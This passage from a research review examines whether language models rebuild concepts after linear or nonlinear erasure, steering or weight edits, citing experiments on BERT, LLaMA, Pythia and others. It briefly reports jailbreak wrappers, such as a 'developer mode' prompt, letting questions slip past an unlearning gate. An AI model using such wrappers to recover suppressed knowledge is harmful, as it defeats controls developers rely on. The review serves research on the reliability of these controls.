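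Some of the apparent recovery could also be information that their erasure method, INLP, never removed. INLP, which predates LEACE, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions the classifier uses. When Belrose and colleagues reran it on BERT, twenty rounds deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet a word's part of speech could still be predicted better than chance.

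Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how much damage INLP does beyond removing the target concept. Removing grammatical dependencies, such as which word is the subject of which verb, took 779 projections. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.12% to 8.74%, but the same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.67%, so the fall is almost no evidence about how much BERT relies on dependencies.

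LEACE gave a clearer result for part of speech. Probe accuracy fell from about 92% to 26%, below the 32% that a probe would get by always choosing the most common class. BERT still predicted 90.18% of words correctly, compared with 93.95% after random erasure. The word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT could mostly copy it and needed part of speech mainly for function words. Its accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but didn't change on verbs.

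Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to one BERT layer at a time. Erasing part of speech at any layer up to layer 8 had only a mild effect on word prediction, and erasing it at layer 11 had the largest effect. Later layers may have repaired the early erasures, or BERT may not use part of speech until its later layers. Accuracy at the output can't distinguish these two explanations. Telling them apart would have required training new probes on the layers above each erasure.

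### Attention to unedited positions

So far the rebuilding has taken place within a single vector. Attention adds another path, because it brings in information from other positions. At position i, a head adds

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,V h_j$$

to the residual stream, where aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to position j, hⱼ is the activation there and V is a matrix that selects what to copy. If a researcher erases the concept from hᵢ alone, every other term in the sum can still carry it. In a passage about Harry Potter, someone might erase the concept at the token "Potter" after earlier layers have already copied it to "his" and "wand". A later head can then collect it from there. The BERT experiments left such a gap: Elazar and colleagues didn't edit the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so some part-of-speech information could have come back from those.

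A concept can also return when no single position contains any information about it, linear or otherwise. Suppose x₁ from the worked example is at the subject's position and x₂ is at the verb's. Knowing whether the subject is plural doesn't help predict whether the verb agrees with it, and neither does knowing whether the verb is plural. Even a perfect eraser would therefore have nothing to remove if it worked on one position at a time. But an attention head that gives the two positions equal weight outputs m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and 2|m| − 1 is the concept. So a guarantee about each activation separately doesn't extend to the whole sentence.

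### Scrubbing every layer

If one erasure isn't enough, a researcher can erase at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in order:

1. Run the text through the embedding step and collect the activations.
2. Fit LEACE to these activations and apply it immediately.
3. Run the next layer on the erased activations and collect its output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer.

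Fitting all the erasers to the unaltered model and then switching them on together may not work, though it would be simpler. Each eraser relies on the class means at its layer, and erasing at an earlier layer changes later activations. An eraser fitted to the old activations could leave the new class means different from each other.

The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and tested on about as many again. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. As a control, they erased as many random directions as LEACE removed. The table gives the average number of bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

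| Model | No intervention | Random erasure | LEACE at every layer | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

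Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Erasing it did much more harm than random erasure, but three of the four Pythia models then did worse than the token-frequency predictor. A model that had lost only part of speech should still predict "the" more often than "theorem", so the scrubbing must have damaged something else too. SAL, an older linear eraser, did even more harm in every model, and the researchers attribute the difference to damage to other features. LEACE may well cause a smaller amount of the same damage.

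The result is consistent with later layers recomputing the concept. Scrubbing every LLaMA layer leaves the model little chance to rebuild the concept and greatly harmed performance, while erasing a concept from a single BERT layer mostly had little effect. However, the experiments used different models and tasks, and the paper doesn't report the effect of erasing part of speech from only one LLaMA layer.

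### Evidence against recomputation after scrubbing

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found little sign of recomputation. They trained a small transformer (three encoder and three decoder layers) to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or convert them into logical formulas. The test sentences put familiar phrases in new places. For example, the model had seen "on the table" modify a direct object, and had to handle a similar phrase after an indirect object. They isolated a subset of the model's weights that handled this case with more than 90% accuracy, then erased either phrase boundaries or grammatical dependencies from every layer.

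After scrubbing, linear probes on the last encoder layer labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences in almost all conditions, and in at most 9.7% in the rest. Kumon and Yanaka infer that any nonlinearly encoded syntax has a negligible effect.

The probes are weak support for that. LEACE guarantees that linear probes will fail wherever it has just been applied, so their failure can't rule out nonlinear information. The measure is also very strict. A probe that labelled 70% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get a ten-word sentence entirely right less than 3% of the time. Samanta and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a failed detector means the information is gone. They trained their autoencoder to stop detecting feature B, until its output for B was no better than chance (a score of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Restoring one number, the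 bias on that output, raised the score to 0.815.

The model's accuracy is better evidence, and it fell to almost zero after scrubbing, except when the researchers removed dependencies from the translation model. If the layers had rebuilt the syntax in a usable form, the model should have kept some accuracy. The scrubbing also seems to have been precise, because probes could still translate individual content words nearly as well as before. Scrubbing every layer of this small model therefore apparently prevented it from recovering the syntax in a useful form.

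This is consistent with the BERT results, because BERT had up to eleven untouched layers in which to rebuild part of speech, while this model lost the syntax again at each layer. Kumon and Yanaka caution that their findings may not transfer to large language models, which have more layers and far more varied training text.

Kumon and Yanaka also tried erasing only the syntax of phrases that modify an indirect object. The correct rule requires that syntax, but the selected weights still got many sentences with those phrases right. The researchers conclude that the model had partly learned, early in training, a solution that doesn't follow the syntactic rule. They didn't identify what the model uses instead, so this solution may or may not rely on surface form.

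### Erasing what nonlinear probes can find

If a vector is statistically independent of a concept, no later layer can recover the concept from that vector alone. Nonlinear erasure aims for this stronger condition. Belrose and colleagues doubted that a general method could achieve it without ruining the activations. They point out that, in the worst case, a network could store a concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

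Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured what the attempt costs. Their method, Obliviator, uses a measure of dependence called HSIC. Ordinary covariance compares the activations with the label as they are. HSIC first passes both through flexible functions f and g and looks for pairs whose outputs vary together:

$$\text{HSIC}(X,Z)=\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

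Here σ₁ is the largest covariance between f(X) and g(Z) over all allowed functions f and g, and the other terms come from further pairs. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent. In the worked example, ordinary covariance is zero, but f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| covaries with the concept, so HSIC detects it. Earlier nonlinear erasers mapped the activations into a richer space and erased linearly there, which stopped linear probes in that space from recovering the concept but did not stop nonlinear probes.

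Obliviator trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original activations high. If the researcher has labels for a task worth preserving, the encoder is also trained to keep the HSIC with those labels high. Obliviator then rearranges the output to make useful information easier to find, and repeats both steps. The main test removed gender from biographies while keeping the person's profession. Others removed race, inferred from dialect, from tweets. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to chance, while the best competing method left it 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and setup.

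The loss of useful information varied widely. It was larger without task labels, larger when the training data linked the concept to the task, and smaller in newer models. Given task labels, Obliviator removed gender from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues take this to mean that the loss depends on how a particular model has entangled two concepts, not only on how they are linked in the world.

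Erasing gender from BERT's representations with Obliviator greatly reduced accuracy at predicting professions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that when gender could be predicted only at near-chance accuracy, profession accuracy was about 61% with task labels and 56% without. LEACE kept 77.3% accuracy on the same kind of biographies, but it prevented only linear probes from recovering gender.

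Simai and colleagues' own method retains about 74% on BERT without using task labels. An encoder turns the activation X into a code Z, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct X from Z and the concept label C. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the HSIC between Z and C. Because the decoder receives C separately, Z doesn't have to contain the concept, but it must contain everything else in X.

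The method comes with a proof about the ideal case. Suppose that the decoder reconstructs every X exactly and that Z is independent of C. Then Z holds as much information about X as any concept-free code could. The argument rests on one identity, which holds when Z is computed from X and is independent of C:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C)$$

The left side is the information that Z contains about X. The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains given the code and the concept, and it is zero when reconstruction is exact. That leaves H(X | C), the most information about X that any concept-free code can contain.

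The proof requires that the concept and some other content together determine the activation, with no two combinations producing the same activation. The concept must also be statistically independent of that other content. The researchers state the result for discrete variables, although real activations are continuous. Training isn't guaranteed to reach either exact reconstruction or independence. Since independence of Z and C is a premise, the theorem shows only that if the method erases the concept and reconstructs perfectly, nothing else is lost. Whether the method erases the concept is an empirical question, which the researchers check with probes and statistical tests on new data.

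Knowledge that a developer wants to remove will rarely meet the condition of being independent of everything else. Knowledge of Harry Potter, for example, overlaps with knowledge of boarding schools, owls and British English. Simai and colleagues simulated such overlap by making the concept depend, to varying degrees, on one of three hidden variables. Probes for the concept stayed at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the code lost more information about the overlapping variable but kept the other two almost intact. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation with 16-dimensional inputs.

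Neither study shows whether nonlinear erasure would stop a running language model from rebuilding a concept. Both mainly trained probes on stored activations. Simai and colleagues did alter a model as it generated text, but they steered it away from toxic language rather than erasing a concept, and they acted on the final layer, so no later layer could rebuild anything. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) note in *MANCE* that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case it can't be inserted back into the model as it is.

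MANCE keeps the original dimensions. It trains a nonlinear probe, moves each activation in a direction that makes the probe less accurate, and limits the move to directions in which nearby natural activations also vary. Every eight rounds it trains a new probe from scratch, because each round of edits can expose traces of the concept that the old probe missed. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, the strongest version left less of the concept than Obliviator for the same damage to other information. The tests again used probes, and the method does not guarantee that a new probe will fail to recover the concept.

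Even a perfect eraser of this kind would remove the concept only from the vectors it edits. The prompt's tokens would still enter the model before the eraser acts (unless the developer also edits the token embeddings), and attention could still combine information from positions that are harmless on their own.

### Visual cues that persist after removal

Image classifiers provide the clearest picture of information leaving the place where someone might erase it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied two common designs, one of them a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens. The classifiers had learned to rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when identifying a bird. For each image, the researchers made a copy without the cue and ran both through the network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from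 the copy, then let the rest of the network run. They scored each replacement by how much of the cue's influence it removed:

$$W_\ell=\frac{z(\text{original})-z(\text{replaced at layer }\ell)}{z(\text{original})-z(\text{copy without the cue})}$$

Here z is the classifier's score for the class it originally chose. A value of 1 means the replacement works as well as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means the replacement has no effect.

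In the early layers, replacing the cue at its original location worked. Traces of the cue then spread to other parts of the image, but for a while the replacement still removed most of its influence. In later layers the replacement stopped working, and in 86.2% to 93.1% of cases W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers. The turning point typically came 57% to 66% of the way through the network. At that point the classifier still used the cue, even though the researchers had removed it from where it first appeared.

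This is different from recomputation, because the information had already moved elsewhere before the edit, so no later layer had to rebuild it. The same could happen in a language model if a researcher edits the token "Potter" after attention has carried its contents to the end of the prompt. In the image classifiers, editing earlier avoids that problem because the replacement removes everything the cue contributed at its location. But a linear eraser in an early layer of a language model removes only a few directions and leaves the word's identity in place, so all the remaining layers could use it.

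## Steering a model while the prompt still names the topic

Unlike erasure, steering adds a vector to a model's activations without removing anything from them. Information from the prompt still reaches every layer, and the added vector has to outweigh it. If an operator steers a model away from Harry Potter and a user asks about Harry Potter, the name is still in the text the model uses to generate each token.

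### Building and applying a steering vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. It starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. In one pair, the model reads a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. One copy ends with the letter for the immediate money and the other with the letter for the larger sum. The researcher records the activation at that letter after a chosen layer (layer 13 of 32 in Braun's Llama 2 model) and averages the differences over N pairs:

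$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ is the answer that doesn't. Braun used 250 pairs per vector. The operator adds αv at that layer as the model generates text. A positive α makes the model more impatient and a negative α makes it less so.

In the original version of this method, the operator adds the vector only at positions after the user's prompt, so the activations at the prompt's own positions stay exactly as they were. Let P be the prompt's positions and G the positions after it. At position i, an attention head above the steered layer adds

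$$\sum_{j\in P} a_{ij}\,V h_j+\sum_{j\in G} a_{ij}\,V \tilde h_j$$

where the tilde marks activations that steering has changed. Steering can alter the weights aᵢⱼ, so the head may attend less to the prompt. But whatever it copies from the prompt is unaltered, and this is true for every new token.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers the prompt as well, adding a vector v, scaled by α, at every token position halfway through the network. This shifts all the prompt's activations by the same amount. If the activations at "Potter" and "Windsor" are h₁ and h₂, their difference after steering is (h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂. The information that distinguishes the two names is intact, although a very large αv could make the difference too small to matter when the model rescales the sum.

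### Models that return to the question

Some models go back to the prompt's topic while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 requests for explanations and steered each response towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoder features, added them at every generated token, and set the strength so that a model's first attempt averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the responses and looked for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right".

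In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while researchers steered it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law in optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models did so in less than 1%. Nothing similar happened in 7,892 responses without steering. Llama-3.3-70B was by far the largest of the five, but the comparison can't separate the effect of size from those of design or training. The count also leaves out responses that returned to the topic without an explicit restart, as happens in the self-repair that follows some ablations.

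To find features involved in these recoveries, the researchers paired the model's unsteered answers with either the right questions or the wrong ones and found 26 features that responded differently. Zeroing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas zeroing similarly active random features gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 features cut recoveries by 30% to 45%. The features therefore contribute, but most recoveries happen without them. About half were more active on text that did answer the question, and zeroing either half lowered the rate, so the features are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

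In one of two controls that help explain the recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered responses as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering vector. If anything, steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

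The other control concerns what happens after the restart, when the vector is still pushing the model off topic. Recent on-topic text might be enough to keep it on course. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries and scored only the later text, on a separate relevance scale:

| Text scored, all under steering | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Response with no on-topic text supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation after on-topic text of matching length | 30.4 |
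| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

Supplying on-topic text accounts for a little under half of the gain from 8.7 to 54.5. For the rest, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be more helpful context than generic text, that correcting itself may activate other mechanisms, or that the vector may indicate what to suppress. Selection could also explain part of the difference, because these episodes counted as recoveries on the basis that the second attempt had improved, while the continuations in the middle row were not selected for improvement.

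This is weak, indirect evidence for a surface route. The question stayed visible in every condition, so the comparison can't show how much the model relied on rereading it. Blocking attention to the question after the restart would test that. The steering also added a competing topic without removing probability, so the model could return to probability without rebuilding anything. The researchers found clearer results when they steered at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50, and they suggest that the extra layers after the steering help the model correct the disturbance. That explanation would fit recomputation, but they didn't test it.

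An instruction in the prompt can strengthen the resistance. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it drifted, its recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They caution that the instruction may simply make the model more likely to write restart phrases.

### Hiding the words that contradict an edit

Experiments on computer code come closer to the missing test, because the researchers could hide part of the prompt. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, asked models to write short functions, such as one that adds up the digits of a number in Java. Every prompt ended with the same formatting instruction. At those final tokens, they edited the keys and values, the stored vectors that later positions use to find and copy information. To turn a digit sum into a digit product, they added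 the average difference between prompts for the two functions in other programming languages:

$$\Delta=\operatorname*{mean}_{\lambda'}\big[\bar Z(\text{product},\lambda')-\bar Z(\text{sum},\lambda')\big]$$

Here Z̄ is the average stored state at the final tokens and λ′ runs over the other languages. Before the model wrote any code, the researchers also blocked its attention to the words that named the original function, so that the prompt couldn't contradict the edit. An edit succeeded if the resulting program passed six tests. These edits generally worked in two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers had chosen these models because they could still write correct code with the description hidden.

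In Mistral-Small-3.2, by contrast, the edits largely failed when the description stayed visible, especially when they had to replace a function that the prompt named. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the edit was too weak to override the visible words. Hiding those words made the edits succeed more often, but Mistral's coding got much worse overall.

This evidence that a prompt can defeat a steering edit is more direct than the restarts, but it doesn't isolate surface form. The activations at the description's positions hold processed meaning as well as token identity, and hiding those positions removes access to both. Mistral may have used a fully formed concept from activations that the edit didn't change. In Qwen, the concept could also come from a running memory of the text that some layers keep. Hiding the description left its contents in that memory, so the researchers had to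 edit the memory too.

They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences to see when a model stores its task away from the words that specify it. Some models could attend only to the latest eight tokens, and others to the whole sequence. Both kinds predicted the sequences almost equally well. Edits at the final tokens that supplied both a function and a language worked in 99% of trials with the restricted models but only 9% with the others, which stored little about the task at those tokens. A model that can always attend to the prompt may have little need to copy its contents elsewhere. But the restricted models also had twice as many layers, so the attention limit may not fully explain the difference.

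In another test, the prompt contained a working program and asked for the same function again. Gemma-4-31B reproduced the program exactly in 39 of 40 cases when the example stayed visible. When the example was hidden after the model had processed it, none of the 40 programs was identical, but 31 were still correct. This resembles the two routes that Feucht and colleagues found in copying, one that repeats the exact tokens and one that carries their meaning.

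### Changing the wording

In the main coding experiments, the prompts used to build an edit described the function in the same words as the prompt that received it, so an edit tied to those words would have looked successful. Christensen and colleagues checked for this with paraphrases, in one case building the edit from three phrasings and testing it on a fourth. Most edits still worked, but at a lower rate. The drop was largest when the edit came from prompts in the same programming language as the test, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce it.

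A simple calculation shows why averaging might help. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes vectors that steer a model towards a target word, such as "bank", from related words such as "treasury" and "lender". Vectors for the same target had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Suppose that five vectors of length 1 each contain a common part and an individual part, that all these parts are perpendicular to one another, and that the similarity between any two vectors is ρ = 0.35. The common part then makes up 35% of each vector's squared length. In the average of all five, its share is

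$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/5}=\frac{0.35}{0.48}\approx 73\%$$

Averaging over phrasings could strengthen a shared concept in the same way, but the part the vectors share isn't necessarily a concept. In *AutoLexSteer*, all five vectors lead to the same target word, so the shared part could include features of that word.

According to Braun's review of earlier work, however, steering vectors often transferred poorly even to slightly reworded prompts, and on some inputs they had the opposite of the intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also lists the prompt template among the things steering depends on.

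Braun's own experiments varied the wording used to build a steering vector but tested every vector on the same kind of question. Across 36 datasets, seven prompt formats produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well on average. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one format also tended to be hard with the others, so the format of the examples mattered less than the behaviour. Braun's explanation for why some behaviours are hard to steer is that a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents them. Because the test questions were all of the same kind, the results are weak evidence of how well a vector works when the user's question is reworded.

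### A gate that ignores paraphrase

A steering method can also use the question to determine whether to steer at all. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* to suppress facts about invented authors. Their method sorts the forget set into topics and records the model's average activation for each. A small, separate text encoder then compares each question with the topics. If none is similar enough, the model runs unaltered.

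If the gate does fire, the method averages the activations for the matching topics. It then removes the part that lies along the average activation on the retain set, with the same kind of projection as in simple concept erasure. It rescales the result to a typical activation length, giving v̂, and subtracts it from the model's activation at one early layer. It then restores the activation's original length, so that only the direction changes:

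$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

Steering a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 1% of the authors raised its forgetting score from 0.07 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a model that had never seen those authors. The steered model's score on other material didn't change. The facts remain in the weights, as with any steering.

Paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference, but vectors extracted from a paraphrased forget set suppressed the facts less strongly. These vectors were equally weak on original and paraphrased questions, so a mismatch in wording between the forget set and the questions can't be the reason. Perhaps the original sentences, which the model had trained on, activated its memory of the facts more strongly.

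The gate may depend on specific words more than the paraphrase result suggests. Turani and colleagues replaced the encoder with BM25, a search formula that scores overlapping words, and the method worked just as well. A paraphrase that keeps an author's name could pass either gate, so the paraphrase test doesn't show what would happen if a user described the author without naming them.

Extra text around a question can also keep the gate from detecting it. The gate fired on 86% of plain questions about the forgotten authors, but on only 74% after the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak prompts, such as one telling the model to enter "developer mode". The unaltered model answers every question that the gate misses. Still, the gate reduced the overlap between the answers to the wrapped questions and the forgotten answers from 0.63 to 0.37.

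Steering can fail even when the prompt plainly names the target. When asked how an author's parents had influenced him, the steered 8-billion-parameter model correctly said they were a florist and a game developer. The 3-billion-parameter model said the mother was a florist and the father a chef.

### Vocabulary or concept

A vector built from passages about Harry Potter might represent Harry Potter, or it might represent the words those passages tend to contain. Braun's pairs provide a simple example of the problem, because the two texts differ only in their final token. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part for the behaviour and a part for the letter. Let c be the difference due to the behaviour, t_A and t_B the parts for the letters, and q the share of pairs in which "B" is the answer that shows the behaviour. The average difference is then

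$$v=c+(2q-1)(t_B-t_A)$$

The letters cancel if q is one half, but in practice steering can still be unreliable. Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments Braun reviews, traced some of the unreliability to models' bias toward particular answer tokens, even with balanced training data.

Turani and colleagues found that a steering vector can work even if it captures only which words a text contains. They built one set of directions from averaged token embeddings, which don't depend on context. These were less precise than directions from middle layers, but at higher strengths they still suppressed the forgotten facts.

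The best opposing evidence comes from code. Christensen and colleagues showed a model a program without describing what it did, then copied the stored state from the final tokens into a prompt that had no example and asked for a different programming language. One function subtracted a number's smallest digit from its largest. Gemma-4-31B wrote it correctly in 87 of 87 cases. This count includes only cases in which the model could already write the function with the example hidden. Without the transferred state, it failed in all ten languages. It wrote a less familiar function correctly in 54 of 64 cases. Programs in Haskell and Java look very different, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the results. However, the experiment replaced a whole stored state, which can carry much more information than a single steering vector.

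Steering also carried over some of the examples' original form. When the researchers used Haskell examples to steer Gemma towards iteration instead of recursion in a Java program, it wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell. It wrote the program differently when they simply asked for iteration in Java.

We can't tell from a vector's direction whether it represents a word or a concept. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to make a model treat the codename "City 12345" as London. Subtracting the codename's average activation from London's gave a vector that also worked well in early layers, but it pointed in a very different direction from the trained vectors. Even trained vectors that differed only in their random starting point had low similarity to one another. A vector can therefore look unrelated to the activation for "London" and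 still make the model answer as if the prompt had named the city.

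## Knowledge edits that attach to particular words

Unlike steering, a knowledge edit changes the model's weights, so it affects every later prompt. The leading family of editing methods, locate-then-edit, finds where in the model a small change most affects one fact and makes the change there. Critics argue that such an edit often links a name to a word instead of replacing a fact. If they are right, the edited model may produce the new answer when prompted in the usual way but respond to other prompts as it did before the edit.

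### From French to English

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with an example from the CounterFact dataset. An unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should change the answer to "English". The new answer is deliberately false, so if a model gives it, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

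The first step is to find the decisive token, whose activation most affects the answer, and the decisive layer, where changing that activation most effectively moves the answer towards the target. The decisive token is usually the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". ROME's procedure of adding noise and restoring activations can find both the token and the layer.

Let W be the MLP output matrix at that layer and k the vector that enters it at "Darrieux", so that the output is Wk. The method searches for a different output, m, that would make the model say "English". It then looks for a change Δ to the matrix that turns k into m and leaves other facts alone:

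$$\min_\Delta\ \sum_{i}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum covers the facts to change and the second covers the facts to keep, whose outputs should stay as they are. The number λ sets how much the second sum counts. For a single edit, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta=(m-Wk)\,k^\top N^{-1},\qquad N=kk^\top+\lambda\sum_j k_jk_j^\top$$

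The effect of the edit on any vector x is therefore

$$\Delta x=(k^\top N^{-1}x)\,(m-Wk)$$

The first bracket is a number that measures how closely x matches k, after adjusting for the facts the edit should preserve. The second is a fixed vector that pushes the answer from "French" towards "English". The edit adds this push whenever the model processes something like "Darrieux" in a similar context.

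In models like Llama, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so k can depend on words before the name but not on words after it. The activation at "Darrieux" is therefore identical in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and the edit makes the same change to both.

### Asking with "is not"

Liu and colleagues tested whether negation affects the output of edited models. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They edited each fact using either a positive or a negated statement, then prompted the model in either form. They measured how often the output exactly matched the edit's target word in all four combinations. When only the edit or only the prompt is negated, the target is the wrong answer,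 so the score should be low. The table gives the percentages for Llama 3 edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once.

| Edited with | Prompt ends in | Multi-CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
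| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The other eight methods gave a similar pattern in Llama 3. On three of the datasets, a model edited to output that Darrieux's language is English would usually also output that it is *not* English.

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both involve searching for a small change that produces a chosen output. The editing objective rewards "English" after "Darrieux" and includes no cases in which "English" would be wrong. The easiest solution may therefore be to link the two words directly, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Standard tests of editing success don't detect this because the target word is always the right answer in them.

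This reading is plausible, but the models may simply be bad at negation. Liu and colleagues didn't run the unedited models on the negated prompts. If the original Llama 3 completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it makes the same mistake about a fact it learned in training. The unedited model also has an identical activation at "Darrieux" in both prompts, so it too must process "not" at later positions. Without results from the unedited models, we can't tell whether the edit overrides the negation or the model would have ignored the negation anyway.

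The negated edits don't settle this either. To edit with "is not English", the method searches for an m that makes "English" likely after "is not". If the rest of the model treats "is" and "is not" similarly, that m will also make "English" likely after "is".

Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but the Wiki-Counterfact results don't support this. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the target after "is not" in only 4.2% to 8.2% of cases, depending on the method. The rate on ZsRE was 83.0% to 88.6% with the same objective, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. The form of the prompts, or how the model handles them, must also matter. The objective still seems to have raised the target's probability on Wiki-Counterfact, because the target was more probable than the old answer in 76% to 81% of the negated prompts, even though the model usually said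 something else.

### Producing an answer without endorsing it

In their other test, Liu and colleagues showed the edited model a statement without negation, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked whether it was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 produced the target for 98.2% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts, but it called only 64.6% of the corresponding statements true. On MQuAKE the figures were 96.7% and 32.8%. Qwen2.5 did worse than Llama 3 on Multi-CounterFact, at 93.4% and 37.3%.

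This test does use the unedited model as a check. The researchers excluded statements on which the unedited model gave no verdict, and those that the model called true both before and after the edit. But they kept statements that it called true before the edit and false after, so the filter removes some successes and no corresponding failures. They also told the model to act as a "strict fact-checker", which may have encouraged it to say "False". It would help to measure how often the unedited model endorses true statements about facts it can already produce.

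Ordinary training seems to create the opposite imbalance. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease, and the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. So when an edited model produces an answer but rejects it as false, this is not just the usual effect of learning something new. The comparison is imperfect because Davidson and colleagues trained on ten paraphrases of each fact and let the models reason before answering, while Liu and colleagues required a one-word verdict.

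Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the facts with new ones. The models stopped producing the old answers but still confirmed them as well as the new ones. The training data included no sentences marking the old answers as wrong. So when a model still accepts "French" after an edit, the problem may not be specific to editing.

A multiple-choice test shows much the same split as the true-or-false test. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, asked edited versions of Llama 3 to choose between the old answer and the new one, in some cases with a third option for uncertainty. One model wrote the new answer, "DC Universe", but picked the old one, "New Gods", from the list. Models edited with the three methods tested wrote the new answer in 58.5% to 78.0% of cases, compared with 18.1% for the unedited model, but they chose it from the list substantially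 less often. Only one of the methods, AlphaEdit, is a locate-then-edit method. The other two compute their weight changes differently, so the mismatch can't be due solely to the objective that Liu and colleagues criticise.

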